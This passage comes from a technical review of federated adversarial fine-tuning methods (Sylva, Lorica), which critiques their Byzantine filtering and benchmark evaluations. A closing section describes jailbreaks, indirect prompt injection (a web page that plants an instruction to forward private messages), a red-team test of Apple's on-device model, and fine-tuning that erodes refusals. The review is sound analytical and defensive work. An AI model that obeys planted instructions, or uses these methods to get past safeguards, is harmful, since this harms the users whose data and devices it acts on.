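with γ = 0.9 in Sylva's experiments. The inverse of this weight is 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹. It counts the first image fully, the second as 0.9 of an image, the third as 0.81, and so on. The total can never exceed 10, however many images there are.

| Images in the class | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.204 |
| 50 | 0.1005 | 0.0253 |
| 500 | 0.1000 | 0.0101 |

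At γ = 0.9, the formula raises the weight of the class with five images but gives classes with 50 and 500 images almost the same weight. If a client had only these three classes, the smallest class's share of the total weight would rise from 0.9% to 2.2%, and the largest would still account for 89%. At γ = 0.99, a class with 50 images would get about 2.5 times the weight of one with 500. Qi and colleagues give 0.5 to 0.99 as the usual range but tested only values from 0.3 to 0.9.

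The class weights had little effect in the default experiments. On CIFAR-10, even a class with 100 images on a client, well below the average of 333, gets a weight of 0.1000, the same as all the others. STL-10 has 5,000 training images in ten classes, so a client has about 33 per class and the average weight is 0.103. Any improvement in these tests must therefore come almost entirely from other parts of the method.

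For the driver with only two pictures of temporary road signs among 200, the signs would make up about 5% of the weighted images instead of 1%, but weighting can't supply the missing pictures.

Sylva introduces the weights gradually because Qi and colleagues found that strong weights could prevent training from converging when a client's data differ greatly from the pre-training data. After each pass, the new weight is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the target. The published algorithm does not make clear whether the weights restart each round or carry over from the last. If they restart from equal values each round, they get only 41% of the way to the target in five passes. If they carry over, they reach the target early in training.

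### A loss with three parts

For an image x with adversarial version x′ and correct label y, client i minimises

h · CE( p(x′), y ) + λ₁ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) + λ₂ · ‖ wᵢ − w_shared ‖²

Here h is the weight for class y, scaled so that the weights of all classes add up to one. The client's adapter is wᵢ, and the shared adapter is w_shared. The first term trains the model to classify the attacked image correctly. The second penalises differences between the model's outputs for the unaltered and attacked images. The third keeps the client's adapter close to the shared adapter, as FedProx does for whole models, but does not constrain the classifier. Sylva sets λ₁ to 20 and λ₂ to 0.001.

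The second term resembles the penalty in TRADES. The first term in TRADES rewards correct answers on unaltered images, whereas the first term in Sylva's first phase rewards them only on attacked images, leaving the second term to keep the answers for the two versions similar. Benign accuracy therefore improves only indirectly, which helps explain why Sylva needs a second phase.

The scaling of h may also matter. With ten classes, h is about 0.1, so if the software averages both terms over a batch in the same way, the second term has about 200 times the weight of the first, rising to about 2,000 times with 100 classes. Such a heavy penalty favours a model whose answers hardly change under attack, even if many of them are wrong. Software often rescales such weights, but the published code or a direct test could show whether the factor is this large.

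Lorica changes the target of the third term by grouping clients with similar adapters into clusters and pulling each client towards an expert model for its cluster. Suppose one weight is about 0.15 on cars that often drive in snow and about 0.85 on the others. A pull towards an overall average of 0.5 would move every car away from a value that suits it, while a pull towards the cluster's expert would not.

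This makes the adapter partly personal as well, but it only helps if the clusters reflect real differences between users. With 15 clients, a cluster may contain only a few, leaving little data to train its expert model. An attacker would also gain more by joining a small cluster, where one false update has more influence.

### Filtering out false updates

Before Lorica's server combines the adapters, it computes a distance for each client that shows how far its adapter lies from the others. It excludes a client whose distance is greater than

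median distance + κ · (median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median of the gaps between the distances and their median. The factor κ sets how strict the filter is.

Suppose five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The median is 1.2. The gaps from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 2.8, and their median is 0.1. With κ = 3 the cut-off is 1.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the server drops the fifth client.

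The example also shows why the filter uses medians. The five distances have a mean of 1.72 and a standard deviation of about 1.1, so a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean would be over 5. The fifth client would pass because its own extreme value had raised the cut-off.

But the fifth client could also be an honest driver who is the only one to film snow. The filter uses only the distance, which is the same in both cases. The driver's car may still be able to use the shared adapter and train its own classifier, but the adapter will never learn from the snow pictures. The filter therefore takes influence away from the users who differ most from the average, who are the users personalisation is meant to help. Qi and colleagues had designed Sylva's weighting to avoid discarding such clients.

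The more closely the other clients agree, the smaller the difference that gets a client excluded. If the fifth client's distance were 1.6 instead of 4.0, the median and the cut-off would not change, and the server would still drop it. The server would keep the client at 4.0 only if κ were at least 28. Lorica's published description gives no value for κ, so it is unclear how many honest clients the filter would exclude in practice.

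A careful attacker can also get past the filter. A Byzantine client that stays at a distance of 1.4 passes every round and can push the adapter slightly in the same direction each time. Several attackers could also upload nearly identical adapters, which would make them look less suspicious than honest clients if the distance depends on a client's nearest neighbours, as in Sylva's weighting.

Lorica's convergence theorem assumes that the filter limits the influence of Byzantine clients, but does not prove that the median rule achieves this. If an attacker evades the filter, the theorem no longer applies. Even when the theorem applies, training can converge to weights that are easy to attack.

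He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, propose a test that does not depend on distance alone. Their method, CLAIR, assumes that honest clients respond to the same few combinations of inputs, so that their A matrices span the same space, but may use them differently in B. For two such clients, subtracting one set of adapted weights from the other gives

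(W₀ + B₁A) − (W₀ + B₂A) = (B₁ − B₂)A

The base weights W₀ cancel out, so the server doesn't need them. It computes this difference for every pair of clients and stacks the results as blocks in one large matrix. Differences between honest clients all have A as a factor, so their part of the matrix has a low rank. A client with a different A affects only the blocks that involve it, which are 14 of 105 if there are 15 clients. An optimisation program splits the matrix into a low-rank part and a part with few non-zero blocks, and the second part shows which client has the different A.

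CLAIR could therefore keep an honest client whose B is very unusual, where a distance filter might drop it. He and colleagues prove that, without noise, the method recovers the shared space exactly, and that it identifies the right clients if the others differ from them clearly enough. They also show that for cooperation to be worthwhile, the gain from averaging must outweigh both the errors in estimating the shared space and the differences between honest clients. Their experiment used a small text-copying task with no adversarial examples.

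CLAIR's standard form can't simply replace Lorica's filter. In LoRA-FA all clients have the same A by construction, so a Byzantine client can do harm only through B, where CLAIR allows differences. He et al. mention a mirrored version that looks for a shared B, but that would restrict B, where LoRA-FA stores everything a client learns. CLAIR also groups weakly related honest clients with the attackers, so a user who needs entirely different features would be excluded here too.

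### Choosing layers for the second phase

After the first phase, each Sylva client merges the adapter into its backbone and retrains a few layers on its own unaltered images. The idea comes from Gen-AF, which measures each layer's sensitivity separately. When Qi and colleagues retrained different combinations of layers on 15 clients' models, the combination with the lowest total sensitivity did not always give the best result, because layers affect one another.

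They therefore treat the choice as a cooperative game in which the layers are the players. A set of layers S has the value

v(S) = benign sensitivity of S − β · robust sensitivity of S

where each sensitivity is the rise in the loss on unaltered or attacked images when the layers in S change. A high benign sensitivity is supposed to show that the layers could still improve on ordinary images. The default β of 5 makes a loss of robustness count five times as much as a possible benign gain.

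The definition does not specify the kind of change. Qi and colleagues refer to the effect of training S, but if the client trained S on unaltered images, the loss on those images would fall, the benign sensitivity would be negative, and v would favour the layers that improve least. The formula makes sense if the change is a disturbance of the weights, as in Gen-AF.

Sylva then computes each layer's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group. When layers are added one at a time, a layer's contribution is the increase in v when it is added. Its Shapley value is the average of that increase over all possible orders.

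Take three layers with the following values:

| Layers in the set | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |

Layers 1 and 3 are the best pair, although layers 1 and 2 look best when measured one at a time. Together, layers 1 and 2 are worth only 4. The Shapley values are 3.2 for layer 1, 1.7 for layer 2 and 2.2 for layer 3, so choosing the two highest selects the best pair.

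The exact calculation covers every possible set of layers, so Sylva uses 300 random orders instead. It then retrains the top 3% of layers. ViT-B has only twelve transformer layers, and 3% of twelve is less than one, so "layer" here probably means a single weight array. If ViT-B has about 150 of these arrays, each client retrains four or five of them, and the 300 orders require about 45,000 evaluations of v, each using the loss on both unaltered and attacked images. Every client runs this step separately, which could be too much computation for a phone to handle easily.

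Shapley values are also not quite the right measure for choosing so few layers, because they give equal weight to sets of every size. In a random order of 150 layers, a given layer has at most four others before it only about 3% of the time. Nearly all the measurements are therefore of a layer's contribution after many others have changed, although only four or five layers will change in the end.

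Lorica uses gradient steps instead of random orders to choose which layers take part in the second phase. Each layer has a gate, a trainable number that controls whether the layer is included. The gates train together, so the gradient for each one reflects the current state of the others. This can account for interactions between layers with far less computation than 45,000 evaluations. But gradient steps may settle on a mediocre combination of layers, and the result depends on the objective having the right form.

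The signs in Lorica's printed objective for the gates (equation 29) don't match the accompanying description. For minimisation to serve the same goal as Sylva's value function, the robust sensitivity must have a plus sign and the benign sensitivity a minus sign. With the signs reversed, training would favour layers whose retraining damages robustness and does little for benign accuracy. The error may be only a misprint, but nobody can reproduce the method from the printed formula.

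In both methods, the second phase uses only unaltered images, so it could cause the same loss of robustness as ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing most layers limits this loss but does not rule it out, and Sylva's algorithm has no rule for when to stop this phase.

The second phase also makes the personal part of the model larger. Each of the big matrices in ViT-B has 768 × 3,072 weights, about 2.4 million, which is more than the entire LoRA adapter. A client that retrains four of these matrices has to store about 38 MB of personal weights.

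### Other ways to personalise a federated model

Sylva's tests include two earlier personalised methods. One, from *Personalized Collaborative Fine-Tuning for On-Device Large Language Models* (Wagner, Fan and Jaggi, 2024), gives each client its own mixture of adapters. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the method compares the clients' LoRA weights to decide how much each client should draw on each of the others. For example, a phone might take 60% of its update from itself, 30% from a similar phone and 10% from the rest.

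Each user then has a different adapter, whereas Sylva gives everyone the same adapter and personalises the classifier that follows it. Different adapters might make it harder to transfer an attack from one client to another. They also prevent clients from pooling everything they learn about attacks, and this pooling is the main reason Sylva shares a backbone.

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, personalise the loss. In its simplest form, each client minimises

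(1 − λ) · (its own loss) + λ · (the average loss of all clients)

A client trains alone when λ = 0 and helps train one shared model when λ = 1. Values in between let it benefit from other clients while limiting the damage Byzantine clients can do. The "adversarial clients" in the title are these Byzantine clients, not people who alter images. Neither method was designed to resist adversarial examples, so Qi and colleagues added the TRADES loss to both for their comparison. They also tested the second method without any Byzantine clients, although it was designed to handle them.

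Newer work on federated LoRA tries to reduce the training each client needs. Gupta and colleagues' HyperLoRA uses a separate network to predict a starting adapter for each client from a short summary of the client's data, which contains class frequencies and the mean and covariance of the backbone's features. The client then trains this adapter further and uploads it. On the server, a second network combines the adapters so that their product comes close to the true average correction, and a third corrects part of the remaining error.

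Gupta and colleagues report that HyperLoRA matches the accuracy of earlier federated LoRA methods with one-fifth as many local training steps. They tested it on images in different styles and settings, so the clients differed in more than their mix of classes. The reduction would save more computation in adversarial training, where every step includes an attack. But HyperLoRA learns to predict adapters that do well on unaltered images, and there is no particular reason to expect those adapters to be robust. The network would have to learn from adversarially trained adapters instead, and its summary of the data might need to include features of attacked images, which each client would have to generate first.

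## What Sylva and Lorica achieved and how far the results can be trusted

Qi and colleagues presented Sylva at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in October 2025. They report that it improves robust accuracy by up to 29.5% and benign accuracy by up to 50.4%. For Lorica, they report gains of up to 35.3% and 55.0%, respectively. Their tables show much smaller gains over the better alternatives, and several entries suggest that something went wrong in the attacks or the scoring.

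### Benchmark results

The experiments simulated 15 clients, split the data among them using a Dirichlet parameter of 10, and used vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), STL-10 and the traffic-sign set GTSRB. Each published accuracy is an average over the clients.

Three of the four attacks, FGSM, PGD and SparseFool, are white-box. SparseFool changes only a few pixels. The fourth attack, PAP, uses the pattern that an attacker prepares on the public base model. Qi and colleagues compared their methods with nine others. Six pair either FedAvg or FedProx with PGD training, TRADES or Gen-AF. The other three are DBFAT and the two personalised methods to which the researchers added the TRADES loss.

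The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with four of the nine baselines.

| Method | Benign | FGSM | PGD | SparseFool | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, PGD training | 39.25 | 45.89 | 42.50 | 48.02 | 44.12 |
| Wagner and colleagues' mixed adapters | 53.02 | 47.21 | 44.32 | 46.71 | 44.35 |
| DBFAT | 53.56 | 45.63 | 44.94 | 48.93 | 48.41 |
| FedProx, Gen-AF | 54.70 | 48.52 | 46.21 | 49.88 | 47.12 |
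| Sylva | 59.03 | 52.88 | 55.03 | 52.68 | 51.89 |
| Lorica | 60.83 | 54.26 | 57.52 | 54.05 | 53.18 |

The headline gains are measured against the first row of the table, which has the lowest benign and PGD accuracy of the nine baselines. Lorica's gains over that row are 55.0% (60.83 against 39.25) and 35.3% (57.52 against 42.50), and Sylva's are 50.4% and 29.5%. Compared with the FedProx version of Gen-AF, Lorica gains 6.1 percentage points in benign accuracy (11% in relative terms) and 11.3 points under PGD (24%).

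Its lead over that baseline under PGD is smaller on STL-10 (5.5 points) and traffic signs (4.0 points). It leads in benign accuracy on those datasets by 6.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. On CIFAR-100, Sylva leads the same baseline by 1.9 points in benign accuracy and 0.9 points under PGD.

Some of the summary figures don't match the results. Lorica's abstract gives gains of 52.2% and 29.9%, not 55.0% and 35.3%. The paper also claims an average gain of 50.2% in benign accuracy over the two personalised baselines, but the average on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and GTSRB is 23%.

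### How much of a difference is chance

The main tables don't report the spread over repeated runs, but Sylva's hyperparameter tests accidentally include a repeat. The tests vary γ, which controls the weights for rare classes. For any class with at least ten images, γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 give practically the same weights after scaling, so the two settings should train the same model. Yet on three datasets, their benign accuracies differ by 0.7 to 1.0 points and their robust accuracies by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

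Differences of about a point can therefore arise by chance. Lorica's lead of 1.8 points over Sylva in benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably real, but its lead of 1.1 points on traffic signs may not be. Sylva's lead of 4.3 points over the best baseline on CIFAR-10 is well outside this range. Sylva also leads by 4.2 points with the smaller ViT-T and by 5.4 points with the larger ViT-L. The benign results are the most reliable evidence because they don't depend on any attack.

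### Which parts of the method matter

Qi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of Sylva's loss, its weighted averaging and its second phase. They report that each part helps on all four datasets, and that the second phase raises benign accuracy substantially with little loss of robustness.

Tests of individual settings show how large the trade-offs are. The table gives benign accuracy, then PGD accuracy. The default uses LoRA rank 4, β = 5, 300 random orders for choosing layers, and a PGD strength of 10 in training, which is presumably the number of attack steps.

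| Change from the default | STL-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% / 41.5% | 80.5% / 72.4% |
| PGD strength 3 | 52.2% / 40.0% | 82.0% / 70.9% |
| PGD strength 20 | 47.3% / 42.5% | 77.9% / 74.0% |
| LoRA rank 1 | 48.7% / 40.3% | 78.4% / 71.6% |
| β = 1 | 50.0% / 40.8% | 81.9% / 70.9% |
| 50 random orders | 48.1% / 39.3% | 78.0% / 70.2% |

Training with a strength of 3 looks attractive for a small device. Robust accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, and benign accuracy rises by 1.5 to 3 points. If strength means the number of attack steps, each batch needs four pairs of forward and backward passes instead of eleven. A rank of 1 would cut the adapter to a quarter of its size, with a loss of at most about two points.

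Accuracy also rose when Qi and colleagues reduced the number of clients from 15 to 12, 9 and 6. They attribute this to less heterogeneous data, but heterogeneity barely changes. With a Dirichlet parameter of 10, the typical deviation in a client's share of a class is about 30% of the average with 15 clients and 29% with six. The amount of data per client changes much more. On CIFAR-10, each client has about 3,300 training images with 15 clients and 8,300 with six. If more data explains the improvement, a user with 200 photographs should expect worse results than any in these tables.

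All methods did worse as the data became more uneven, and Lorica's lead over Sylva grew. But even at a Dirichlet parameter of 3, clients would average 333 images per CIFAR-10 class, with a typical deviation of about 184. Few would lack a class, so the tests are little evidence of how the methods would perform for users who photograph only a few kinds of things.

### Time, memory and uploads

Qi and colleagues timed the methods on five machines. The table gives the results for the slowest, the Jetson AGX Orin. The baseline is federated averaging with TRADES, which trains and uploads the whole model.

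| Model | Method | Memory | Time per pass over the data | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Whole model | 4.86 GB | 1,130 s | 13.8 s |
| ViT-B | Sylva | 3.14 GB | 910 s | 0.8 s |
| ViT-B | Lorica | 2.73 GB | 800 s | 0.7 s |
| ViT-L | Whole model | 11.43 GB | 2,410 s | 48.2 s |
| ViT-L | Sylva | 6.63 GB | 1,700 s | 1.1 s |
| ViT-L | Lorica | 5.37 GB | 1,380 s | 0.9 s |

Lorica cuts upload time by a larger proportion than computing time, but computing accounts for most of the hours saved in these tests. Training ViT-L for fifty rounds of five passes each would take about 96 hours with Lorica and 167 hours with the whole model. Faster uploads account for only 39 minutes of the difference. However, the tests used a fast local network. At 10 megabits per second, the whole model would take about 16 minutes to upload each round and Lorica's adapter about four seconds.

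Lorica, which uses LoRA-FA, needs only 13% less memory than Sylva on ViT-B and 19% less on ViT-L. This adds to the doubt about the earlier memory figures for LoRA-FA, which were always half of LoRA's.

The upload time for Wagner and colleagues' method also lacks a good explanation. It was 3.0 seconds on ViT-L, compared with 1.1 for Sylva. The Lorica paper attributes Lorica's advantage over this method partly to not uploading the classifier, but even a 100-class classifier has less than 5% as many weights as the LoRA adapter. Most of the extra time must come from something else, perhaps the exchange of trust weights between clients.

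None of the test machines was a phone. ViT-B needs 2.73 GB, which might fit in a high-end phone's memory, but 250 passes at the Orin's speed would take about 56 hours, and the phone would have to stay cool and charged throughout.

### Attackers among the clients

In Lorica's Byzantine tests, 5% to 15% of the clients were malicious, which means one or two out of 15. Some flipped the labels of their training images. Others used MPAF, an attack that in its usual form uploads greatly enlarged updates to drag the shared model towards a bad one. Since Sylva has no defence of its own against malicious clients, Qi and colleagues added a median or a trimmed mean to it for the comparison.

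Both attacks are a fairly easy test for Lorica's filter, because an enlarged update lies far from the others and neither attack is designed to stay inside the cut-off.

Label flipping and MPAF are also designed to reduce the model's overall accuracy. Zizzo and colleagues showed that malicious clients can make robust accuracy collapse while leaving benign accuracy largely intact. A defence meant to preserve robustness therefore needs testing against such attackers too.

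### Models that do better under attack

On CIFAR-100, ViT-B trained with FedAvg and PGD has 12.45% benign accuracy and 25.27% accuracy under PGD attack. A model's accuracy against the best attack can't exceed its benign accuracy on the same images, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

Accuracy is higher under attack than on benign inputs in too many of the results for this to be an isolated misprint. Both federated versions of PGD training score higher under PGD than on benign inputs on all four datasets. On CIFAR-100, all nine baselines score higher under at least one attack than without any, and so does Sylva, with 26.95% benign accuracy and 28.95% under SparseFool.

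There are several possible causes, some of them innocent:

- The robust figures may count only images that the model got right before the attack. Lorica's 57.52% on CIFAR-10 would then mean that 35% of all test images survive (0.6083 × 0.5752).
- The benign and attacked images may come from different samples, for instance if the attacked ones include training images.
- The software may have computed the attacks on a different copy of the model, such as the shared model or the one before the second phase. The results would then measure transfer attacks, although the paper calls them white-box.
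- The effect may be real. The attack uses the correct label to compute the change, and a network trained only on attacked images can learn to read the label from the change itself.

The last explanation fits the pattern best, because the gap is largest for methods that train only on attacked images. Even if it is correct, the reported figures still overstate robustness. An attacker who knew of this weakness would submit the original image, so the true robust accuracy in the CIFAR-100 example is at most 12.45%.

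Correcting such entries would make the weakest baselines look worse and Lorica's relative gain larger, but the same procedure also produced Lorica's figures.

### One attack step that does more damage than many

Lorica keeps 57.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD but only 54.26% under FGSM. PGD should lower accuracy more than FGSM at the same perturbation radius, and it does for all nine baselines on this dataset. Sylva also shows the reverse order on all three sizes of vision transformer, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

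This pattern is a classic sign of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer point towards the changes that would fool it. PGD relies on those gradients, so it can miss these changes, while the model stays vulnerable to attacks that find them by other means. Sylva heavily penalises differences between benign and attacked outputs, which could cause gradient masking because it rewards a loss that looks flat around the training images.

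A larger radius for FGSM than for PGD could also reverse the order, but it should have done so for the baselines too. If the adversarial examples were generated on an earlier copy of each model, PGD could weaken more than FGSM, because its many small steps fit the attack more closely to that copy. On the other three datasets, the published results for the two methods are in the normal order or nearly equal, which counts against gradient masking as a general property of the method.

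The anomaly matters because Lorica's lead is largest under PGD. It beats the best baseline for each attack by 11.3 points under PGD, 5.7 under FGSM, 4.8 under PAP and 4.2 under SparseFool.

PAP does more damage to Lorica than PGD does, although a PAP attacker never sees the personal weights. A white-box attacker could use the same pattern, so the white-box figure should be no higher than 53.18%. This holds only if both attacks had the same perturbation limit, and Ban and Dong used a fairly large one when they introduced PAP.

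### The missing radius

The Sylva and Lorica papers do not give the perturbation radius, ε, where they describe their attacks. Robust accuracy cannot be interpreted without it, because robust accuracy equals benign accuracy when ε = 0, and every model fails when ε is large enough.

PGD overturns only about 5% of Lorica's correct answers on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' hardened network lost nearly half of its correct answers, and Hua and colleagues found that parameter-efficient methods on an ordinary base model stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256. A loss as small as Lorica's would be remarkable at that radius, so it may reflect a smaller radius, such as 1/255, or a weak attack.

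The heavy consistency penalty could also explain the small loss of accuracy under attack, since it trains the model to keep its answers stable whether or not they are right. Lorica's benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 61%, which is low for a pre-trained transformer and fits that explanation.

### What AutoAttack would add

Neither paper reports AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning by hand. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the model gets it right under all of them:

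- A version of PGD adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary classification loss.
- A second version uses a loss based on the differences between class scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- Square changes random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients can't stop it.

The second loss prevents a common failure. Suppose a model gives the correct class a score of 10 and two others scores of 4 and 1. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which class the model picks, but it makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The gradient of the ordinary loss then vanishes, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

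The alternative loss, in its basic form, divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Here the ratio is (10 − 4) / (10 − 1) = 0.67 before and after the multiplication, so the attack still works.

On Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model scored almost 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A drop that large would exceed Lorica's lead over the baselines, though the baselines would probably lose accuracy too.

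A complete evaluation also needs an attack adapted to the defence. For Sylva, the obvious one starts from another client's finished model, which gives the attacker the shared adapter but not the victim's classifier. To make up for that, the attacker could train many classifiers on public images with different class mixes and look for a single perturbation that fools them all. PAP is a weaker substitute because the attacker prepares it on the original base model, without the adapter. The published tests therefore don't show how well personalisation protects one car from an attacker who has extracted the model from another.

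### Comparison with models trained centrally

When Qi and colleagues trained ViT-B centrally with LoRA-FA, it reached 69.4% benign and 62.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the attacks were the same, Lorica's benign accuracy is 8.6 points lower and its robust accuracy 4.6 points lower. Part of this loss comes from dividing the data among clients to keep it private.

Other models do much better on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' centrally trained network had 87.3% benign accuracy and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. In the FedProphet experiments, Tang and colleagues trained a whole-network baseline across 100 simulated clients, and it had 79.7% benign accuracy and 56.8% robust accuracy. Its reported robustness is about the same as Lorica's, but its benign accuracy is 19 points higher, without personalisation. The perturbation radii may differ, so the robust figures are not strictly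 comparable, but the benign ones show how much ordinary accuracy Lorica loses.

More recent robust transformers are a better comparison. Hua and colleagues tuned a LoRA adapter on a robust Swin base and averaged 81.4% benign accuracy and 44.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 across five datasets, some of them harder than CIFAR-10. A natural baseline would give every client such a base and let each one tune a classifier or adapter locally. Qi and colleagues didn't include it, so it is unclear whether federated adversarial training adds anything once the developer has made the base robust.

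Making a robust base model takes a lot of computation, which *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness of pretrained large vision transformers* (Lv, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common obstacle to adversarial training of large vision transformers. But the computation needed for a strong test is a poor reason to omit it. If Sylva's default PGD strength means ten steps, training runs up to 2,500 attack steps on each image (250 passes of ten). Testing with 100 steps and ten random restarts takes 1,000 steps per image, and there are fewer test images than training images.

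### A sound test for personal models

A result should state the radius, the way it measures the size of a change, the number and size of the attack steps, and which copy of the model the attacker has. Some simple checks then catch most faulty evaluations:

- With ε = 0, accuracy under attack equals benign accuracy.
- As ε grows, accuracy doesn't rise, and with no effective limit it falls to nearly zero.
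- PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM at the same radius, and more steps or restarts don't help the model.
- A white-box attack does at least as much damage as one from the public base or another user's copy.
- An attack without gradients does no better than one with them.

An average over clients can hide a personal model that is much less robust than the others. If 14 clients have 60% robust accuracy and the fifteenth has 22.5%, the average is 57.5%, the same as Lorica's, so the published averages don't rule out such a case. A better evaluation would report benign and robust accuracy for every simulated user, and the number of users whose personal model does worse than the shared one.

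The measured accuracy of the worst-served user tends to be too low, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is partly bad luck. If 15 users all had a true robust accuracy of 57.5% and each had 50 test images, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 12 points too low. With 667 test images each, roughly what CIFAR-10 provides for 15 users, it would be about three points too low. An experimenter can avoid this bias by using half of each user's test images to find the worst-served user and the other half to measure that user's accuracy.

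The test should also include users with few images and missing classes, and some users' surroundings should change after training. Data collected by real people would be better than a random split of CIFAR-10, since two people's photographs of the same class can look different. Zizzo and colleagues' handwriting experiment used real writers and scored each one separately, so this kind of test is feasible even with thousands of users.

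## Language models on phones: hostile text and personal adapters

An assistant on a phone reads messages and web pages, writes answers and may operate other apps. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change it by 1/255, as they could a pixel value, so text has no natural counterpart to ε. Often the attacker doesn't need to keep the change small. A small pixel change hides an attack from people who look at the image, but the assistant may read a web page before any person does. If the assistant also accepts pictures, an attacker can compute a small pixel change or simply write text into the picture.

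A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it normally refuses. The person typing it is usually the phone's owner. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the assistant reads for the owner, who is then the victim. For example, the owner might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to forward private messages. If the assistant obeys, it takes a wrong action that may be impossible to undo.

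*Not What You've Signed Up For*, an early paper on planted instructions, used them to compromise real applications. AgentDojo (2024) is a benchmark for testing such attacks and defences on models that use tools. *ContextLure* (2026) describes a newer version of the attack, which exploits harmless conversation history.

A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it resists planted instructions. Forwarding a message is harmless when the owner requests it, so the model has to distinguish who gave an instruction as well as what the instruction is. The fine-tuning results below concern harmful requests, so they don't show whether a personal adapter makes planted instructions more effective. At a guess, it might if its training examples teach the model to follow any instruction in its input.

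### A test of Apple's on-device model

For *A First Look*, the AI-security company CyCraft attacked a beta version of Apple's on-device model in June 2025. Apple's system combines the model, which has an estimated three billion weights, with a guardrail that scans inputs and outputs.

One test used 196 prompts designed to override rules that a developer had given the model. Apple's system blocked 70.4% of them, compared with 69.5% for Qwen3-4B and 55.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. Apple's lead over Qwen was about two prompts. Writing key words of the rules in capitals raised Apple's figure to 76.0%. All the attacks came in the user's own message, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models resist instructions planted in a web page.

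Apple's system scored 99.5% for resisting 2,280 jailbreak prompts, mostly because the guardrail stopped them before the model replied. CyCraft also had another language model repeatedly rewrite 50 harmful requests based on the system's answers. Reviewers judged that 13 of the requests (26%) then led the system to give technical detail that could help an attacker. As with images, testing with a fixed set of attacks makes a system look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts.

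CyCraft sells security products, and Apple may have changed the system before release. The test also didn't cover personal adapters.

### How fine-tuning changes refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a language model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after tuning on school maths problems, film reviews or code. Adding harmful examples weakened refusals further. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), earlier studies found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can severely reduce a model's safety.

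One likely reason is that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports this finding from earlier work. Tuning on examples that all begin with a direct answer makes such openings more likely, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from them. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety by tuning it on harmless examples picked for their resemblance to harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients.

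Results for models small enough for phones are mixed. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA tuning on maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful data did. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), harmless LoRA tuning raised the refusal rate of a three-billion-parameter Llama from 82% to 95%. This is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

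Harmful training data has a much more consistent effect. In the same study, attacks on LoRA-tuned Llama and Qwen models succeeded 94–96% of the time when 5% of the training examples were harmful questions with answers.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They scored replies from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly they helped with a harmful request. For each model and type of attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

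Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.85 after malicious attacks and 0.35 after harmless tuning. These figures measure how badly tuning can go rather than what an average user should expect, since nobody personalising a phone would search for the most harmful settings.

The training settings matter greatly, however. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), LoRA tuning on harmful data gave an attack success rate of 1.3% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 67.5% at 0.00005. A low rate might therefore protect a personal model from some bad examples, but the model may also learn little about its user.

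Counting refusals can miss some of the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a server model, still refused many requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, but some of its answers were abusive or threatening.

None of this gives the phone's owner much new power, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training directly. The risk is to people who never meant to remove it, such as a family sharing a device or an owner who gets dangerous advice from a model tuned on ordinary messages.

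### What four-bit compression does to refusals

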